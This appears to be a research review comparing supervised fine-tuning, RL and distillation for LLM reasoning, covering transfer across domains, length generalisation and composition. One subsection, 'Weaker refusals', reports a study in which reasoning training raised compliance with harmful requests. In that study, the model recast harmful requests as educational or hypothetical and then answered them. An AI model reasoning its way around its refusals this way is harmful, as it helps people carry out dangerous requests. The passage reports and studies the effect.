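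These figures assume a suitable teacher already exists. Developers also need access to its token probabilities, which many proprietary models do not provide, and the method is hard to apply when teacher and student divide text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues' approach needs only the teacher's text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher's reasoning patterns must be compatible with the student's and that the teacher must offer abilities the student's training has not already covered, so a higher benchmark score alone is not enough.

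Large developers have adopted the method anyway. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers to train its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on the model's own attempts. Training time depends strongly on how much the student writes. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), combining distillation with RL soon took less time per step than RL alone, despite the larger teacher, because the student had learned to give shorter answers.

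### Mistakes that the teacher's scores miss

A low score from the teacher does not show whether a mistake can still be repaired. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, tested this by having the teacher continue from the student's faulty text and, with the same budget, from an earlier point. The difference between the two models' probabilities identified repairable mistakes less accurately than chance. The researchers then used the teacher's continuations to decide whether to keep an attempt or go back. Their student scored 57.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 51.7% for the best alternative, a difference of about two problems.

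*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines what small student models, with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, learn from on-policy distillation with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. In all 27 combinations of student size, training setup and benchmark, the trained student solved fewer problems in a single attempt than it had solved in 32 or 48 attempts before training. Problems it had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement. By this measure, distillation mostly made existing ability more reliable.

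One version of the largest student was an exception. Before distillation, it solved 12 of the 30 problems on the 2026 AIME at least once in 48 attempts, and afterwards it solved 21. On-policy distillation can therefore widen the range of problems a student can solve, at least when the student is strong enough to make useful attempts.

When the smaller students learned to reason at length, they often began failing to end their reasoning. In the setup where they had first learned the format from short solutions, the smallest student ended its reasoning in 58% of its answers during the first five training steps, but in only 11% during the next five. The largest student's share fell from 62% to 21%. Training mainly preserved endings that came after a correct answer, which had made up about half of the largest student's endings but only 4% of the smallest student's.

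The smallest student often wrote down the correct value and then kept reasoning until it reached the limit. The teacher's scores did not help it stop, because in a typical overlong answer, the teacher never assigned a probability above about 1 in 10 million to ending the reasoning.

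## Does reasoning learned in one domain carry over to others?

Most of the models described so far were tested on new problems of the kind they had trained on. A model that has learned a general way of working should also improve on problems with different rules or subjects. In early 2025 a widely cited study found that SFT made a model worse on such problems while RL made it better. Later experiments found strong transfer after SFT too, provided the demonstrations contained long reasoning, training lasted long enough and the base model was capable enough.

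### New rules for a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which handles text and images, on two tasks. In the first, the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. With a 4, a 5, a 7 and a king, for example, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 works under the training rule and (13 − 5) × (7 − 4) under the test rule. In the second task, the model had to follow a route through city streets. It gave turns as compass directions, such as "north" or "east", in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

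A first round of SFT taught the model the answer format. The researchers then trained that same model further with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation for each. In further tests, they kept the rules but changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. The table shows scores, in percent, on the changed tasks.

| Task | What changed | Shared start | More SFT | RL |
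|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Values of face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Values of face cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Words for turning | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Words for turning | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | Cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Some of these differences matter more than others. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, so SFT's decline there is a loss of one route, while RL gained eleven. On the card game with new values, RL gained only three or four points. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is the most striking result, especially since the commands for going forward and stopping stayed the same. It may have been so large because the paper's example routes begin with a turn and a route ends after repeated failure at one step, so a model that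 kept using compass directions would fail at once.

The two methods also used different training material. The SFT demonstrations were short expert answers without long reasoning. During RL, a program checked the model's attempts, and the model could try again after a failure. RL raised the card game score under the new rule by only 0.5 points with one round of checking, compared with 6 points with ten.

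Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on imperfect attempts that included errors and the program's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself rather than from its data. They tested only one other kind of data, which is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Changing the value of a king is a narrow test. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on mathematics helps with science, programming and everyday requests. They first compared more than 20 public reasoning models with their base models, using an index that divides a model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics:

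TI = (ΔR outside mathematics / ΔR in mathematics) × 100

A model that improved by 50% in mathematics and by 10% elsewhere would have an index of 20. On other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, all nine had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. But the RL models all started from purely pretrained models, while seven of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which already followed instructions well and so had more of that ability to lose.

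The researchers removed this difference in their own experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which has only been pretrained, on 47,000 mathematics problems. SFT used correct long solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, while RL used only the correct final answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
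| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT gains carried over to science and planning, where SFT came close to RL or beat it, but not to programming or the simpler tasks. The HaluEval result probably has little to do with knowledge. Its questions call for a yes or no, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a model at 2.3% must usually have given no answer that the scoring program could read. Huan and colleagues describe a related problem in which the SFT model, asked for a resignation email, inserted words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" and reasoned at length about a simple task.

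### Eight passes instead of one

The SFT model in that experiment made only one and a half passes through its data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that this was too little. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct long solutions, again written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass, the results followed the familiar pattern. AIME accuracy rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, programming gained only about five points and science about three, and instruction following fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

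They then trained the model for eight passes and tested it along the way. The figures are averages over three training runs, in percent except for the last column.

| Passes | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
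| 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

None of the training problems came from programming or science. In the paper's main run, the model ended at 55.1% on programming and 63.3% on science. The paper gives two values for the base model's science score, 41.8% and 44.1%, and the science gain is about 20 points with either.

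The dip comes within the first quarter of the first pass, when the answers suddenly become more than twenty times as long. They average 23,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many probably never reached a conclusion. After half a pass, the model derived an unmanageable fourth-degree equation on one geometry problem, wrote repeatedly that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. After eight passes, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem but corrected it after a second method gave a different result.

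Repetition matters more here than the number of updates. After 640 updates of 32 demonstrations each, a model trained on eight passes through 2,500 demonstrations scored 59.9% on science, while one trained on a single pass through all 20,000 scored 46.8%. This agrees with the repetition study by Kopiczko and colleagues, who tested mostly mathematics. Sixteen passes through the full set caused no general harm as long as the learning rate fell during training. When the researchers doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, scores eventually dropped in almost every area, including mathematics.

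Short training probably doesn't fully explain the poor transfer that Huan and colleagues found. Their SFT model lost 8 points on programming after about 138 updates. The model trained by Ren and colleagues had already gained almost 11 points after 160 updates, each with half as many demonstrations. Even Ren and colleagues' separate one-pass run improved programming, and it raised the HaluEval score from 54.7% to 76.0%, whereas the score fell almost to zero in Huan and colleagues' run. The two groups may have scored answers differently. For example, Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring instruction following, because a long chain of thought can easily break a rule about length or format.

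The recovery varied by model. Qwen3-8B-Base gained about nine points on science but only two on programming. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on programming, but its instruction following was still 13 points below its starting level after eight passes. Google's Gemma3-27B-Base rose from 8.2% to 50.3% on science. Its starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of the gain must have come from learning to give a usable answer.

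### The same problems with different solutions

Ren and colleagues also kept the training schedule the same and changed the demonstrations. One set used the same mathematics problems but left out the reasoning before each solution's final write-up. Another paired those problems with the short, mostly human-written solutions in NuminaMath. A third contained long solutions to the number puzzle Countdown, and a fourth QwQ-32B's long solutions to programming problems. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base's results, in percent, after eight passes through each set.

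| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final write-up only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Programming, long reasoning | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

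Reasoning transfers in both directions. Training on programming raised AIME accuracy to within six points of the level reached by training on mathematics. Most of the gain comes from the long reasoning, since training on only the final write-ups of the same solutions added just two points on AIME and four on science.

Training on NuminaMath lowered every score in the table, and training longer recovered little or none of the loss. Someone who experimented with such data could easily conclude that SFT never transfers. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions, which often skip steps. The comparison with the write-ups supports this explanation, since both sets are short and use the same problems. But the write-ups came from a related Qwen model, so they were probably also more familiar to the student, and familiarity helped in the earlier comparison of human and model-written solutions.

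The most informative case is Countdown, a puzzle that needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Training on it nearly tripled the AIME score, though it can't have taught the model geometry or number theory. The model must already have known the mathematics and learned from the puzzle to search for longer, check results and abandon failed attempts. So a procedure carried over from the puzzle, and the training also drew out knowledge from pretraining. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, a larger but weaker model, barely improved at mathematics after training on the same puzzles, rising from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME and from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH-500.

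### A model too weak to benefit

The smallest student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, did not benefit from training on long solutions, even in mathematics. After eight passes through the main set, its score fell from 5.7% to 5.0% on AIME, from 9.1% to 7.0% in programming, and from 14.3% to 9.4% in science. Its answers to science questions averaged about 28,000 tokens, close to the limit. On one number problem, it identified the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the limit.

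Ren and colleagues describe the model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks, but their detailed results include exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the model rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. Training on the final write-ups alone also raised its science score to 27.1%, roughly the level of guessing, and its answers were about 1,800 tokens long. So the long demonstrations had hurt its science score, probably by leaving it unable to finish its answers. The four-billion-parameter version did better on science, rising from 14.6% to 37.9%.

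It is unclear what separates capable base models from weak ones. Size matters within the Qwen3 family, but InternLM2.5-20B shows that size alone is not enough. The Qwen3 models were also pretrained on a lot of reasoning-heavy text, which may have prepared them for long solutions. None of these studies varied the pretraining data while keeping model size fixed.

### Weaker refusals

Persistence can also carry over to requests that a model should refuse. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. The base model complied fully with 20.0% of them. Although none of the training data was harmful, full compliance rose to 53.7% after training on the long mathematics solutions and to 23.3% after training on only the final write-ups.

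The base model often refused in a sentence or two. The trained model tended to begin with a warning, then describe the request in its reasoning as educational or hypothetical, and then answer it. A search for such phrases found this pattern in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% after training on the write-ups. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to look for a way around any obstacle, including refusal.

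The comparison is good evidence that the long reasoning caused the change, since the problems and final solutions were identical. It is less clear which part of the reasoning was responsible. Compliance rose together with the telltale phrases across stages of training, but this correlation doesn't show that the phrases led to the harmful answers. The effect may also be larger or smaller in a finished assistant, because the base model had no separate safety training.

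### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on the same problems, with the same batch size, length limit and number of updates. SFT did much better on all five reasoning tests. It scored 66.0% on AIME, against 19.7% for the better of two RL versions, and 55.1% on programming, against 44.0%. Results on following instructions and other general tasks were mixed.

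This does not make SFT the better method in general. The SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions, which the RL model never saw, and the researchers did not match the total computation. Their RL run also seems to have gone badly, since Huan and colleagues used RL to bring the same base model to 55.7% on AIME in only 140 steps. Ren and colleagues warn that the result depends on their reward design.

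Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the data for SFT and RL more closely. In a typical comparison, SFT uses one correct solution per problem, while RL uses many attempts. Their RL run on Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, used eight attempts at each mathematics problem and raised the average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT with one correct solution per problem did as well as RL in mathematics but worse on those twelve tests.

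They then gave SFT more of what RL had seen:

- With one solution for each of the roughly 10,000 problems that RL had managed to solve, transfer improved slightly, although the training set had become smaller.
- With as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in total, SFT came close to RL.
- With another 98,000 or so incorrect attempts, which brought the total to RL's 138,000, SFT transferred about as well as RL. Wrong answers had also done little harm in the experiments on damaged demonstrations.

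Transfer also depended on which model wrote the solutions. Solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model led to better transfer than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of the two worked best. With 138,000 examples, 90% of them from the RL-trained model, SFT transferred better than RL.

These results are evidence against the claim that the SFT loss prevents transfer. They do not show that developers can skip RL, because RL produced most of the best training data and determined how many solutions each problem received. Part of the measured transfer also reflects whether the model gives readable answers. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, far below guessing.

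Hou and colleagues propose that larger training sets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods in the solutions and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger sets covered more of the rare methods, and student models trained on them used those methods more often on the tests outside mathematics. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the rare methods caused the improvement, since larger sets also contain more examples of everything else.

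*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) gives separate evidence that variety helps. One version of OLMo3-7B went through SFT on varied solutions and another on similar ones, and both then went through the same RL. On puzzle types absent from SFT, pass@8 was 16.9 points higher for the version trained on varied solutions. RL had included those puzzles, so the variety may have helped mainly by giving RL a better start.

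### Instructions that never change

A simpler explanation for the card game results is that the model stopped using the rules in its prompt. Every training prompt said that face cards count as 10. Because that sentence never changed, it did not help predict the answer, so SFT did nothing to preserve the model's use of it.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. The researchers then kept the new prompt but accepted only the old words, and the model succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still play but wasn't following the new instruction.

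To prevent this, they replaced the four commands with different random words in every demonstration and explained the words in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried demonstrations that included a chain of thought, and compared all these methods with RL started after a few steps of SFT. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in percent.

| Training | Sokoban, usual words | Sokoban, numbers | Cards, J = Q = K = 10 | Cards, J = Q = K = 5 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
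|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| Chain of thought | 100 | 80 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| Chain of thought, varied instructions | 100 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied instructions solved the problem in Sokoban and in the card game when face cards were worth 5. They hardly helped with the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, in which the face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. That rule requires calculating with larger numbers than the model had practised on, and the model became good at this only after training on chains of thought. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, scoring 6% after training with varied instructions and 86% after training on chains of thought.

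Unchanging instructions can't fully explain the original contrast between supervised fine-tuning and RL either, because the RL model in that study also trained under a single rule and still improved under the new one. RL usually changes a model less, which may have preserved the model's ability to follow instructions.

These comparisons favoured SFT in several ways. The SFT models learned from chains of thought written by a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained by RL on the same tasks. Lin, Sang and colleagues also reported each method's best checkpoint, a saved version of the model, chosen by its average score on the tests themselves. With Llama, RL was a weak baseline, reaching only 43% on the Sokoban puzzles it had trained on.

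### Why one curve rises and another falls

In the card game, longer training eventually made transfer worse, which is evidence against too little training as the explanation for poor transfer there. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiment with Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested many checkpoints. Accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen. Llama's accuracy under the old rule kept rising while its accuracy under the new rule fell, so ordinary measures of overfitting did not reveal the decline.

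The early rise came from more than learning the format, since Llama had mastered that by checkpoint 50. RL applied to later checkpoints restored much of the lost accuracy but never raised it above the earlier peak. It worked only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. In that range, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training puzzles, so its attempts included both successes and failures for RL to compare.

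Jin and colleagues conclude from this that RL repairs what SFT has damaged rather than adding a better ability to generalise. But their comparison favours SFT, because they picked its best checkpoint using scores under the new rule. A developer who doesn't know how the rules will change wouldn't have those scores.

They also looked for the cause in the parameters. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix of parameters M into directions and strengths:

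M = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V are directions, and Σ holds the strength of each. The strengths barely changed during SFT or RL, but the directions rotated. This rotation closely tracked how accuracy under the new rule fell and recovered.

The card game and mathematics experiments differ in several ways at once. Some of the differences have direct tests behind them.

| Difference | Card game, rise then fall | Mathematics, dip then recovery | Tested on its own? |
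|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Short answers | Long chains of thought | Yes, on both tasks |
| Instructions | One fixed rule | Many different problems | Yes, on the card game and Sokoban |
| Stopping point | Early is best | Late is best | Yes, within each task |
| Starting model | Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 | Mostly Qwen3 | Only for mathematics |
| Change at the test | A rule that contradicts training | A new subject | No |

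The length of the reasoning is the best-supported explanation for transfer. A chain of thought was the deciding factor under the new card rule, and in mathematics it produced most of the transfer to science and programming. Length may also explain the timing. Further training on short answers mostly strengthens the one fixed rule because they are easy to fit. Long chains of thought are hard to fit, and a model that has only begun to learn them keeps writing without reaching an answer. This explanation of the timing is plausible but untested, because Lin, Sang and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint for each method. Accuracy under the new rule might also eventually fall when the demonstrations include reasoning.

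The starting model probably affects the size of the final gain more than the direction of the curve. Qwen2.5 models appear in both sets of results, since Ren and colleagues also saw a dip and recovery when they trained several of them on long mathematics solutions.

How the test differs from the training may matter a great deal. Under the new card rule, writing 10 for a king is wrong, so the better a model has learned the old rule, the more it has to suppress. By contrast, nothing in a mathematics solution contradicts what a programming problem requires. Training on long solutions to Countdown improved a model's mathematics, while training on short answers to the card game, an almost identical puzzle, made a model worse at that game when the card values changed. To separate the effect of solution length from the effect of the kind of change, researchers could train one model on the card game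 with long solutions and another with short answers, then test every checkpoint on both the changed rule and an unrelated subject.

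## Can a fine-tuned model handle longer problems and new combinations of skills?

A model whose reasoning carries over from mathematics to programming may still fail on a longer version of a problem it was trained on. Length generalisation means solving problems longer than any in the training data, such as multiplying five-digit numbers after training on three-digit ones. Compositional generalisation means combining skills in ways that don't appear in the training data. Suppose a model has separately learned a function g that reverses a string and a function f that removes repeated neighbouring letters. To compute f(g("hello")), it must reverse the string to get "olleh" and then drop an l to get "oleh".

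Fine-tuned models often fail at longer problems and new combinations of skills. Most failures seem to come from what the demonstrations didn't specify, but there is also a hard limit on what a model can work out without writing intermediate steps.

### Longer multiplication

In the best-known failure, reported in *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. They listed every pair of numbers up to three digits by three and four digits by two, and held back a fifth for validation and testing. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on the held-back problems, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

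GPT-3 fine-tuned on solutions that showed every step of long multiplication was again nearly perfect at the trained sizes and failed completely beyond them. Much longer training did not help either, whether for sixty passes through the problems with answers alone ($50,000) or forty passes through the worked solutions ($40,000).

The wrong answers were often partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can tell that 347 × 286 ends in 2 without doing the rest of the calculation. Dziri and colleagues used the statistics of the task to predict which shortcuts like this a model would learn, and GPT-3 learned them. They concluded that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, match parts of a problem to calculations they have seen and may be inherently unable to solve complex problems of this kind.

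The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. When all the examples are small, several rules can fit them equally well. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) use sorting as an analogy in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* If no list in the examples contains a duplicate, a learner cannot tell whether to sort the list or to remove duplicates and then sort it. Similarly, long multiplication with at most four digits never needs more than four rows of partial products. A model that learned to write at most four rows would get every training problem right but fail on five-digit numbers.

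### Two operations on strings of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) found similar failures with much simpler material. They trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

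The models were perfect on combinations they had trained on. In one test, they had trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth, the position shift done twice. They got the intermediate string right every time but the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. In another test, they had trained on the two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. They always got the intermediate string wrong and the final answer right, evidently because they kept to the order they knew, and the order doesn't affect the final result.

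Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data. But the models may also have learned from that data to ignore part of the instruction. In the first test, every training example that began with a position shift had the letter change as its second operation. A model could therefore learn to apply a letter change after a shift without reading which operation the prompt specified. The card game models discussed earlier had a similar problem, since the rule in their prompts never changed during training.

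Changes in length caused the same kind of failure. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or removed letters to make four. Models trained on a single number of operations failed when that number changed.

A little extra data fixed much of the problem. The models learned the missing combination quickly when it made up only about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples. That is almost certainly too few to have covered the test strings themselves, so the models more likely learned from them which rule to follow.

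The paper also gives a mathematical bound on how badly a model can do on new problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound should hold with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If every test problem is longer than every training problem, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The bound is therefore consistent with a model failing on longer problems, but is not evidence that the model will fail.

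The small models were trained from scratch on strings of letters and may not behave like large pretrained ones. A later version of the paper adds models of up to three billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. All of them followed similar trends, so size alone is unlikely to explain the failures. However, the large models were also trained on a narrow set of artificial problems, which could have taught them to ignore parts of the instruction. The results are good evidence about narrow fine-tuning but weaker evidence about models that train on thousands of varied problems.

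### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 25 functions that change a string and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what each one did. In the first stage, they used SFT to teach the model each function separately. The model wrote solutions with the function's definition in view, and the researchers then trained it on the correct ones with the definition removed.

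In the second stage, the researchers compared SFT with RL on problems that combined two functions. For SFT, they used repeated rounds of rejection sampling, so the model trained on its own correct solutions. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in the second stage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Second stage | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
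| RL on single functions | about 90 | below 25 | near 0 |
| SFT on two-function problems | not given | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on two-function problems | not given | 64 | 27 |

Knowing the functions was therefore not enough for the model to combine them. After RL on two-function problems, it could also solve some problems with three or more functions, which it had never practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that RL on individual skills did not reliably teach a model to combine them, although RL on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

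The errors explain much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. After SFT, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function, and over a third put the functions together incorrectly. After RL on two-function problems, no answer ignored the combination, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

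The RL model's advantage on hard problems also grew with the number of attempts. On problems with five functions, it was 4 percentage points ahead of the first-stage model when each had one attempt, and about 25 points ahead when each had 1,024. By the pass@k test, RL had widened the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues did not find this on ordinary mathematics benchmarks.

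Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL can teach composition and that SFT on the same data cannot, but the two methods shared only the problems. The SFT demonstrations came from a model that usually ignored the combination, so there were few good examples to learn from. Some correct answers may also have come from bad solutions. For example, removing repeated neighbouring letters leaves "nar" unchanged, so a solution that skips this function can still reach the right answer and pass the filter. RL can also reward these lucky answers, but it learns from the many failed attempts too.

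The experiment did not include demonstrations from a teacher that combines functions correctly, and neither did Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They pretrained a model on chains of symbol replacements. Training it on its own correct answers brought early gains that then levelled off, while training it with RL led it to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues more generally that SFT often limits models to the kinds of solution they have seen, which would make the choice of demonstrations very important.

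*Select and Improve* (2026) provides evidence for this. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite field (a number system with a limited set of values), where each calculation uses the previous result. When the SFT data included some two-part chains, later RL greatly improved the model on chains of three to five parts. When SFT covered only single calculations, RL on the same chains brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, where RL taught composition without any combined examples in SFT. Pretraining may have helped their model, since it typically includes a lot of code with nested functions.

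### When demonstrations do teach composition

*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest positive result for learning from demonstrations. The researchers trained an eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each fact is like "the capital of the United States is Washington", and a two-step question combines two facts, as in "who is the mayor of the capital of the United States?" The model trained on each fact on its own and on many two-step questions, but the researchers kept 5% of the facts out of those questions. They used these held-out facts to test the model on pairs of relations it had never seen together.

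A model trained to give only the final answer learned to answer new questions with familiar pairs of relations, but only after very long training. It never learned to answer questions with new pairs, even after millions of steps. A model trained to write the intermediate entity first was nearly perfect on familiar pairs within about 4,000 steps, and with suitable data it also became nearly perfect on new pairs.

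To explain the difference, the researchers traced how information moved through the layers. Without a written step, the model has to find the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, which have learned to look up only the facts that served as second steps in training. When the model writes down the intermediate entity, it starts again from the bottom layer and can look up the second fact as it would any single fact. Even a two-layer model could learn to do this.

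The model was largely unaffected when fewer than 20% of the two-step demonstrations had a wrong final answer. Demonstrations that got both the intermediate and the final entity wrong did much more harm, even at 5% or 10%.

Both studies trained small models from scratch to write intermediate steps, but Yao and colleagues found almost perfect composition while Zhao and colleagues found almost none. The variety of the training data is a likely reason. Yao and colleagues' data combined 200 relations in many ways, so the model couldn't infer the second relation from the first and had to read both. Zhao and colleagues used only three combinations of two operations, so their model could sometimes guess the second operation from the first. The single facts in Yao and colleagues' data also let their model practice each step separately. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of combinations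 while keeping everything else fixed.

Yu and colleagues cite this study in their survey as evidence of genuine reasoning. That is a generous reading, because the task requires only two successive lookups. The question always names both relations, so the model never has to decide which facts to combine. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simple skills are much harder to identify in realistic problems.

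Fine-tuned language models can also combine skills they learned separately. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), models trained on individual skills had to combine three of them without having seen a combined example. Models trained on all the skills together, using ordinary chains of thought, solved 82.3% of the string problems. Formatting the demonstrations so that one chain could continue from another raised this to 86.7%. On Skill-Mix, which requires a short text that uses several language skills, the share of texts with full marks rose from 28.2% to 33.1%. Both formats used the same amount of training data, so the format itself made a difference.

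### What a model cannot do in a single step

All the failures so far are failures to learn, but transformers also have a limit that holds no matter what they have learned. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at the same time. A longer problem adds positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers for steps that must happen one after another.

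Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups n times. The obvious way to follow the ball takes n steps, because each position depends on the one before. Some of the work can be done in parallel, but as far as theorists know, the number of layers a model needs still grows with n. A 30-layer model that must answer immediately may handle 20 swaps or even 200, but no choice of parameters would make it correct for every number of swaps.

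A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their size grows moderately with the input. The cup problem lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has ruled it out.

A model can get past this limit by writing intermediate steps. It can write the ball's position after each swap, read it back and work out the next one, so each new token needs only a small calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the number of written steps adds to what a transformer can compute for an input of n tokens, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

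| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and no known practical example |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following the ball |
| About n² | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

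For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10 steps, while n² is a million. A short chain of thought therefore does little for a long sequential problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, adds that transformers can carry out any computation if the number of steps is unlimited.

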